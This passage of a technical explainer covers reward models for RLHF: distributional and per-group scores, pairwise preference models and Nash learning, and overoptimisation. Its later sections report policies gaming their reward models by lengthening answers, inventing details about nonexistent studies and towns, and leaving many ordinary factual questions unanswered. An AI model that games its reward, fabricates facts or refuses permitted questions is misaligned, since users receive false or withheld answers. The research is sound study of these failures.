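| Mean and variance, average | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Score levels, average | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Score levels, low quantile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The improvement came from using the low quantile, which gives low scores to responses that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself: when both versions used the average, they did worse than a single score. The low quantile is still a rule for combining people's judgments. It is a cautious rule, because a small group's strong dislike can greatly lower the score of a response that most people want.

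Comparisons also leave the standard deviations poorly determined. Suppose a prompt has one pair of responses, with means of 1 for A and 0 for B. Standard deviations of 1 and 1 predict the same choices as 1.4 and 0.2, because the squares add up to 2 in both cases. But the low quantile is higher for A in the first case (−1.3 against −2.3) and higher for B in the second (−2.3 against −0.5). The network can only distinguish such cases by generalising from other prompts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels of how good individual responses are, which determine the means and variances that comparisons leave open.

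### A score for each group or person

A distribution shows that people disagree, but not which people prefer which answer. If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, the policy can give different answers to different groups. In the opening example, the average value is 2.6 if the 60 percent get A and the 40 percent get B, compared with 2.0 if everyone gets B and 0.6 if everyone gets A.

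Sometimes everyone has to get the same policy. Gölz and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who argue that standard training may follow a majority group and ignore a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy to raise the average score of whichever group is worst off. In the example, that policy gives A five sixths of the time and B one sixth, so both groups average 0.83. The method ignores group size, and it helps the majority here only because the majority's values are smaller numbers. Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing satisfaction between groups. Comparison data don't allow this, because they don't determine the prompt offset in each group's scores.

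Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that depends on a user's groups. They compare its performance for each group with that of the best single policy for that group alone, rather than with its performance for other groups. Groups can overlap, since a user may be young, a programmer and a beginner in English. With *K* such groups there can be 2<sup>*K*</sup> combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. The method combines the policies it maintains for a user's groups and updates them from that user's one comparison. It achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for every group at once. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and in inverse proportion to the share of users in the smallest group.

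They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than choosing among a chatbot's open-ended answers. The benefit also depends on group membership helping to predict preferences. If it doesn't, the worst-case bound is no better than before.

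Personal reward models go further but have little data for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) therefore builds every person's score from the same few functions:

$$r_n(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{nk}V_k(x,y)$$

All raters' comparisons train the shared functions *V<sub>k</sub>*, and each rater *n* has a short list of non-negative weights *w<sub>nk</sub>* that add up to one. This resembles the weighted attributes of earlier reward models, except that training finds the attributes and each person has their own weights. If three functions are enough, a new user adds only two unknown numbers, which could be estimated from a modest number of comparisons. The score will still predict preferences poorly for someone whose tastes don't fit any mixture of the shared functions.

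An accurate personal score doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for up to 100 scripted users who wanted different speeds, heights or energy use. Some users' reward models were much harder to optimise than others, so the robots trained for those users performed worse. Training for the easier users first, and reusing the resulting policies as starting points, made average satisfaction 1.2 to 2.1 times as high as with the best rival method. Whether language models have the same problem remains to be tested.

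### Who decides how the scores are combined

A separate score for each user suits matters of taste, such as length or tone. It does not settle whether a chatbot should help a user deceive someone else, because the answer also affects that other person, whose preferences are not included in the user's score. Developers still need a common rule for such requests.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, every method of turning any set of individual rankings into a common one has at least one of three faults: it sometimes overrules a unanimous preference, it sometimes lets a third option change the order of two others, or it always follows one person. The Borda count has the second fault, which is why including C put B ahead of A in the five-rater example.

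People who know the rule can also exploit it. If the three raters who prefer A in the earlier example falsely rank B last, A has six wins, C five and B four, so A gets the top score. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. People who give ratings can do the same by exaggerating. A paid annotator who judges a few anonymous pairs has little reason to bother, but an organised group that supplies much of a product's feedback might try it.

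The developer's engineers currently make most of these decisions, often without treating them as decisions about people. They choose who rates, which pairs the raters see, whether to drop or outvote dissenting labels, and which loss to minimise. Halpern and colleagues argue that standard training hides a choice between values inside a statistical procedure, because it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

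*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* would move part of that choice to a jury whose potential members are the personal reward models. It adds a stage of "democratic filtering" and a way to adapt the jury as preferences change. A jury makes it easier to see whose preferences count, and anyone who objects can ask for different jurors. But somebody must still decide which models may serve, how to combine their scores into a verdict, and which questions to send to the jury. A reward model fitted to the same people's preferences cannot make those decisions.

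## Models that score pairs of responses

A developer can train a pairwise preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that raters prefer the first. The model doesn't place each response on a single scale, so it can predict that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The model learns from the same comparisons as before. If *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) is the network's output, the predicted probability is

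$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,A,B)\big)$$

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which *s* is always the difference between two separate scores.

A language model reads text in order, so swapping the two responses can change the prediction. It might give A a 60 percent chance of being the better response when A comes first, but give B a 55 percent chance when B comes first. Nie and colleagues put the better response in a random position during training to discourage this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, warn that predictions still depend heavily on the order even after such shuffling. Averaging the predictions from both orders removes the conflict (here A gets 52.5 percent) but doubles the computation.

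### The cost of comparing every pair

An ordinary reward model needs *n* passes through the network to score *n* responses. A pairwise model needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 passes to compare every pair. For 64 responses, that is 2,016 passes instead of 64, and each pass processes two responses instead of one.

A knockout tournament finds a winner with only *n* − 1 comparisons, but when preferences form a cycle, the winner can depend on the order of the matches. With three responses in a cycle, whichever one sits out the first match always wins the second. Comparing each response with only a few others also keeps the number of comparisons low, but the result depends on which others are chosen.

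### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this cost with their General Preference Model. The network reads each response separately, as an ordinary reward model does, but outputs a short vector instead of a score. A fixed formula then compares two vectors. In the simplest version, each vector has two entries:

$$s(A\succ B)=a_2b_1-a_1b_2$$

Rotating B's vector (*b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>) by 90 degrees gives (−*b*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>), and *s* is the dot product of A's vector with this rotated one. Swapping A and B only changes the sign of *s*, so the two probabilities always add up to one. The network runs once per response, and the remaining arithmetic takes almost no compute.

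If both vectors have length 1 and point at angles θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, the formula becomes sin(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>). Suppose A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. B's score against A is sin 120°, or 0.866, so the probability that B is preferred is σ(0.866), or 0.70. C has the same score against B, and A has the same score against C because sin(−240°) is also 0.866.

No single score can reproduce this cycle or any other. The three gaps between single scores around a cycle always add up to zero, but the three scores from the vectors add up to 2.6.

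The same two entries can also express an ordinary ranking. If all the responses lie within a half-circle, each one beats those at smaller angles and there are no cycles. However, a higher-ranked response does not always win by a larger score. With responses at 0, 60 and 150 degrees, the one at 150 beats the one at 0 with a score of 0.5, while the one at 60 beats it with a score of 0.866.

Longer vectors give the model more freedom. The full version splits a vector into *k* blocks of two entries, compares the responses in each block and adds up the results:

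$$s(A\succ B\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{2l}b_{2l-1}-a_{2l-1}b_{2l}\big)$$

The weights λ<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) come from a small network that takes only the prompt as input. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2*n* entries can reproduce any pattern of preferences among *n* responses. Their trained models use only two to eight entries and have to compute each vector from the text, so the theorem does not guarantee that they fit well.

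### Training a policy without a score

A probability of winning becomes a reward only once the developer specifies an opponent. If the opponent is fixed, for example the reference model, each response's average chance of beating it is again a single score. Nash learning, the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), instead looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

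$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here *P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the solution a von Neumann winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding a KL penalty for both players makes the solution unique.

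The three-response cycle is easy to solve by hand. Let the policy write A, B and C with probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub>. Its chances against rivals that always write the same response are:

- Against A: 0.5 + 0.2(*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub>)
- Against B: 0.5 + 0.2(*p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)
- Against C: 0.5 + 0.2(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

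The three differences in brackets add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative, and the policy loses on average to the rival with the negative difference. The only policy that never loses on average therefore writes each response a third of the time.

Maximising a score gives no such protection. Suppose raters prefer B to A 72 percent of the time instead of 70, and nothing else changes. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit scores B about 0.03 points above C and about 0.05 above A. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises this score always writes B, even though raters prefer C to B 70 percent of the time. The Nash policy changes only slightly, to 32 percent A, 32 percent B and 35 percent C.

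However, this variety depends on the cycle. If one response beats every other by even a small majority, the Nash policy without a penalty always writes that response, so it does not always protect a minority's favourite. Koriyama and Liang also argue that preparing for an adversarial opponent is pessimistic and may not be the right objective for a generative model.

Computing the solution is harder than maximising a fixed score. If a policy that always writes A repeatedly switches to the best reply to its current response, it moves to B, then C, then back to A. The Nash-MD algorithm from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this cycle by training against a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. Munos and colleagues proved that it converges for policies small enough to store as a table, and tested versions for neural networks on text summarisation. Koriyama and Liang point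 out that the required mixture, which multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities, is hard to sample from in practice.

### Results with the General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues trained their model and a Bradley–Terry model on the same collection of about 80,000 comparisons. With a starting model of 2 billion parameters, the best version of their model scored 82.3 on RewardBench, and the Bradley–Terry model scored 74.9. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6.

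They also built four small datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on several criteria. A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on another criterion. The General Preference Model got 100 percent of the pairs right on all four datasets. A single score can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, or 66.7 percent. The Bradley–Terry model got between 50.0 and 62.9 percent, which the paper likens to random guessing, though on three of the datasets it came close to that limit. The cycles came from changing the criterion between pairs, so the test shows that the vectors can fit cycles but not that people's preferences contain them.

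The developers next tested the preference model by training policies with two self-play methods, SPPO and their own General Preference Optimization (GPO). In both, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the preference model compares each response with the others, and the update makes the winners more likely. SPPO scores each response by its average probability of winning, and GPO by its average *s*. Each response still gets one number at each update, but that number depends on the other responses the policy currently generates.

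The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds. In this benchmark, GPT-4-turbo compares the policy's answers with its own. "BT" stands for Bradley–Terry and "GPM" for the General Preference Model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Preference model size and method | Win rate, BT (%) | Win rate, GPM (%) | Length-controlled, BT (%) | Length-controlled, GPM (%) | Extra length with GPM (%) |
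|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 | 17 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 20 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 22 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 65 |

Policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates in every comparison, but lower win rates in all of them after correction for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may put more weight on thoroughness. A simpler explanation is that the policies raised their raw win rates mostly by writing longer answers.

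### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results from the same kind of preference model by changing how the policy uses it. Their policy writes eight responses to a prompt. In each block *l*, every response *i* gets an average score *ŝ<sub>l,i</sub>* against the other seven. The algorithm standardises these averages separately in each block before adding them:

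$$\hat A_i=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,\frac{\hat s_{l,i}-\mathrm{mean}(\hat s_{l,1},\dots,\hat s_{l,8})}{\mathrm{std}(\hat s_{l,1},\dots,\hat s_{l,8})}$$

This keeps a block with large scores, perhaps one that tracks length, from outweighing the others. A controller also measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each block. If one block's share grows too much, it lowers that block's weight and raises the KL penalty.

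With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the new policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 percent (43.2 in the paper's appendix) for group relative policy optimisation with a Bradley–Terry reward. The new policy's answers were 15 percent shorter. It led on three other benchmarks by smaller margins, including 8.33 to 7.69 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

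Very little of this gain seems to come from representing cycles. A single block can hold a cycle, as the vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees show, yet with one block the policy reached only 44.2 percent. Two blocks gave 51.9 percent and three gave 56.5, but adding more did not help. Umer and colleagues also tried standardising all three blocks together, which lowered the result to 52.3 percent, and switching off the controller, which lost 3.7 points. The controller has no effect with one block, because that block's share is always 100 percent, so the controller accounts for part of the improvement from extra blocks.

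A developer could apply the same treatment to several ordinary scores, such as separate outputs for correctness and clarity. None of the five comparison methods in the study did this, so developers might get most of the benefit without a pairwise formula.

### A Markov chain over responses

Koriyama and Liang propose another way to use pairwise preferences. Their method starts from a response *y* and draws a replacement *y*′ with probability

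$$P(y'\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{U(y,\,y')}$$

where *U* is larger when raters are more likely to prefer *y*′ to *y*. Repeating the step gives a Markov chain, a random process in which each draw depends only on the one before. The proposed policy is the distribution that the chain settles into. For a symmetric three-response cycle and a reference model that writes each response equally often, that is again a third each.

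The chain can also help a user who asks for another answer. Suppose each of three users has a different favourite among the three responses. Independent draws from the Nash policy take three attempts on average to reach a user's favourite. Moving each time to the response that most raters prefer to the current one takes two on average, but so does drawing at random without repeating a rejected response, so this example is weak evidence for the method.

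Koriyama and Liang's main theorem concerns preferences that nearly fit a single scale. For such preferences, the first step of both the Markov chain and a simple Nash algorithm nearly matches ordinary training on each response's average preference over the reference model's responses. From the second step on, both methods add almost the same correction for cycles. In a simulation with 20 options, the two methods' final policies nearly coincided. If the cycles are weak, a developer therefore gains little by choosing one method over the other, and may get most of the benefit from only two rounds of training. Koriyama and Liang did not train a language model, and how to sample replacements efficiently is still an open problem.

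### Representing cycles or reading both responses

RewardBench consists of separate pairs, and a single score can always order one pair correctly, so the General Preference Model's lead there cannot come from cycles in the test. It also cannot come from reading both responses together, because the network computes each vector without seeing the other response. The extra outputs may help, and so may the training loss, which divides *s* by 0.1, a value tuned on validation data, while the Bradley–Terry loss had no such factor. The lead shrank from 7.4 points to 1.3 with the larger starting model, which suggests that the small Bradley–Terry model was a weak baseline.

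Modeling cycles in human preferences offers limited gains in accuracy over a single score. Suppose raters judge responses in separate groups of three, and 4 percent of the groups form a cycle, which is about the rate in pooled human choices without ties. The best possible single score would then get 1.3 percent of the pairs wrong.

A more obvious advantage of reading both responses together is that the network can directly compare two long answers whose separate vectors would be almost identical. Nie and colleagues tested this on Meta's chat characters by training two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the same comparisons, one that scored each response alone and one that read both. Three annotators judged each pair, and the table shows accuracy on test pairs where all three agreed.

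| Training labels | Separate scores (%) | Joint reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| All three labels per pair | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| One random label per pair | 71.0 | 72.5 |

Reading both responses together added 1.5 to 2 points whichever labels the team used. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and the gain does not depend on cycles, since the test used separate pairs. But in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the models that picked the better of two responses did worse than the one that rated each response alone, although the models that picked had little training data.

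Meta uses both kinds of model in production. The model that scores responses separately guides reinforcement learning, where the policy writes many responses to each prompt and comparing every pair would take a lot of computation. When the team tests a new version of the policy against the old one, there are only two responses per prompt, and the pairwise model can read them together in a single pass. Nie and colleagues calculate the new version's win rate with both models, which makes it harder for a policy to pass by exploiting errors in the model used to train it.

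## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the score

Meta's check with a second model is useful because training pushes a policy towards responses that its own reward model overrates. Across ordinary responses, the reward model's overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out. They stop cancelling out once the policy writes more of the highest-scoring responses, because many of those are overrated.

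### A best-of-*n* example

The following example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A policy writes three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Response | Share of the policy's responses (%) | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 49 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overrated | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Given two responses of different kinds, the reward model picks the better one 92 percent of the time, because the overrated kind is rare. Best-of-*n* selection finds that kind more often as *n* grows:

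| *n* | Overrated response chosen (%) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The first few extra samples mostly replace mediocre responses with good ones. Beyond four, more samples mainly give the overrated response more chances to appear, so quality falls while the score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning has the same effect. The best policy under a KL penalty would write the overrated response 10 percent of the time when β is 0.1 and 86 percent when β is 0.02.

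Quality can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, according to research described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The outcome depends on which responses the reward model's errors favour. If the rare response had a true quality of 0.95, the reward model would still overrate it, but more samples would always improve quality.

### The curves from 2022

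Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the gold model's labels on 100,000 comparisons. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

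The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it (this β is not the penalty strength). Both values differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

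In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β, so policies could improve for longer before declining. More data also raised the gold score, although reward models of every size were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes through the same data did no better than one, but one pass through four times as much data did much better. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, so its effect was only like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

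They attribute the two terms in the curves to different kinds of error. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of quality. If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, that is 0.75 points. Such noise makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, but it never makes quality fall. A fall requires larger errors on unusual responses. For instance, a reward model may learn from answers of ordinary length that longer is better, and then go on rewarding length in answers that are far too long.

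### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory limits the gain from *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* to roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses and *p* is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean, and *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses. Data therefore helps very slowly. If data is the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 relevant comparisons would take a trillion.

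Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score from best-of-*n* selection rose almost linearly with √log *M*. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted nearly as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but *M* and √*M* fitted far worse. They selected and reweighted existing responses and did not train policies.

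Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies using models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of reinforcement learning, 41 to 66 percent of the rise in the score had no matching rise in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which the team attributes to the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the gold score fell slightly.

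Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, can also overoptimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this can happen before training finishes one pass through the data.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they include few of the responses the policy will later write. In the example above, selecting with a reward model that is 92 percent accurate gives worse responses than no selection once *n* is large. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores tended to rise through longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models that scored from 49.8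 to 68.5 on their benchmark produced about equally good policies.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. If all the responses the policy is likely to write have nearly equal scores, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the scores rank every response correctly.

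Reward variance is the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Group relative policy optimisation divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, which enlarges small gaps between scores but enlarges the errors in those gaps just as much. The size of the gaps does not affect best-of-*n* selection, which only picks the highest-scoring response.

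The experiment to test the theory used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked responses in the same order as the gold model but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the first five, the sixth, and the gold model, all adjusted to a common scale.

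| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on dataset responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps between its scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one imperfect reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, the improvement correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with the average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they rest on a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to improve the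 policy slowly.

High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise as much. Long training on an imperfect reward model made the gold score level off sooner and sometimes fall.

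*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified policy, some reward errors can help training. In the simplest case, the push towards a response is its probability times its advantage. A mediocre response with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.1 gets a push of 0.05, while an excellent one with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 0.5 gets only 0.005. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response, and scoring that response too low prevents this. Errors on very unlikely responses do little harm unless long training makes those responses common. Shang and colleagues also weighted ranking errors by how much harm they were expected to do. The weighted measures usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

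### Length and other biases

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, response length accounted for 14 to 30 percent of the rise in score that the gold score did not match. One kind of policy went from 218 to 847 tokens per response. Formatting accounted for up to 35 percent of the unmatched rise, and some of that overlaps with the share due to length.

The policies also learned worse habits than writing long answers. The team asked them about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Policies trained on a reward model built from Qwen invented details 97 to 100 percent of the time, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. Policies trained on one built from Llama did so only 17 to 30 percent of the time, but they left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two reward models were trained on pairs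 from the same pool and were equally accurate on held-out pairs.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to keep such habits out of the score by changing the reward head. Their model describes each response by a list of factors θ<sub>*k*</sub>, and all responses share one list of weights Φ<sub>*k*</sub>:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k\theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k,\Phi_k\ge 0$$

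The model treats both lists as uncertain, and its training loss penalises departures from a prior distribution that favours values near zero. Only a few factors should then affect any one score, and factors that do not predict choices consistently should lose their weight. On test pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. With 1,000 training comparisons, the new model matched the RewardBench score of a plain model trained on 20,000. But length can keep its weight if raters consistently choose longer answers, because the prior favours simple explanations whether or not they are correct.

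The evidence from trained policies is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that PPO raised one policy's average on eight benchmarks from 62.8 to 75.0 percent, but its listed scores before training average 67.5. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from two of the eight benchmarks. For a second policy, the paper reports a gain from 55.7 to 62.3, but the listed scores average 62.1 before training and 62.3 after. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained version of the first policy in 51 percent of their judgments and the original in 31 percent. That comparison does not show whether an ordinary reward model would have done as well.

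### When correcting one bias strengthens another

If answers are getting longer, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this can introduce a different fault. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a published reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one. The strong penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the policy's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia from 56 to 41 percent, while multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts. One plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words.

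Removing the reward for length also discourages whatever accompanies length in the policy's responses, which may be padding in one policy and careful qualification in another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of test responses can give identical results for a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses or train a policy, then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the results along with their quality.

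They also retested a published correction that cut the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. After the correction, however, all four of the strongest reward models favoured shorter answers when comparing responses to the same prompt. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length preference had been in either direction. Policy training depends on these score differences between responses to the same prompt.

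### Using the reward model's internal vectors

A different remedy uses the vector *h* from which the reward head computes the score. Two responses can get similar scores although their vectors are far apart, or different scores although their vectors are close. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use the vectors to smooth the scores within each group of responses. If **r** is the list of original scores, the new scores are

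$$\tilde{\mathbf r}=(I+\lambda L)^{-1}\mathbf r$$

The matrix *L* records how similar the vectors are, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. Suppose three responses score 3, 1 and 0, the first two have a similarity of 1, and the third resembles neither. If λ is 1, smoothing changes the scores to 2.33, 1.67 and 0.

With group relative policy optimisation, this smoothing raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 36.3 to 42.9 percent for one policy and from 34.9 to 37.6 percent for another. Measuring similarity by the scores alone barely helped, and using the policy's own vectors helped moderately. Assigning the reward model's vectors to the wrong responses made results worse than no smoothing, so the vectors seem to carry useful information. The method could still hide a real difference in quality between two long answers with almost identical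 vectors.

### Separating three causes of failure

A policy may do badly because the reward model had too little data, because its loss was wrong for the labels, or because no single score fits the preferences. Different experiments can detect each cause:

| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Fit the same reward model to more comparisons from one gold model | The policy's gold score rises |
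| Wrong loss | Fit different losses to the same gold labels, from the same starting model | One loss gives a better policy, even with plenty of data |
| No single score fits | Use labels from people, or from several gold models that disagree | More data and other losses do not help, but separate scores or a pairwise model do |

The evidence is clearest for the amount of training data. Wang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring of 64 responses and measured how much of the rise in score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. That share fell from 42 percent with 5,000 training pairs to 25 percent with 20,000 and 17 percent with 80,000.

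Aouad and colleagues partly separated the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. In one version of their experiment, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so the pairwise loss was correct by construction. The gain still grew very slowly with more data, which means a wrong loss cannot be the only reason. The loss can also matter. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, reward models fitted in three ways did about equally well in best-of-*n* selection, but policies trained with PPO on two of them soon got worse.

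None of these experiments can test the third cause, because a gold model is a single score. It never produces a preference cycle or represents two people who disagree, so there is always a correct score for the reward model to learn. A simulation could use two gold models that give weight to different qualities, and pick one at random to label each comparison. If the policy still scored badly on one of them with unlimited data, but improved once the reward model's input included which gold model had given each label, the single score would be the cause. The earlier test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, came close to this design, but it evaluated reward models rather than policies trained on them.

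Such a simulation would show how much harm disagreement can do, but measuring how much real people disagree requires asking the same people to repeat comparisons and having different groups judge the policy as training proceeds.

Gao and colleagues point out that labels may also not reflect what people want, a problem their design misses. If raters consistently make the same mistake, the reward model will only learn that mistake more precisely from more data. Detecting the mistake requires evidence from outside the ratings.
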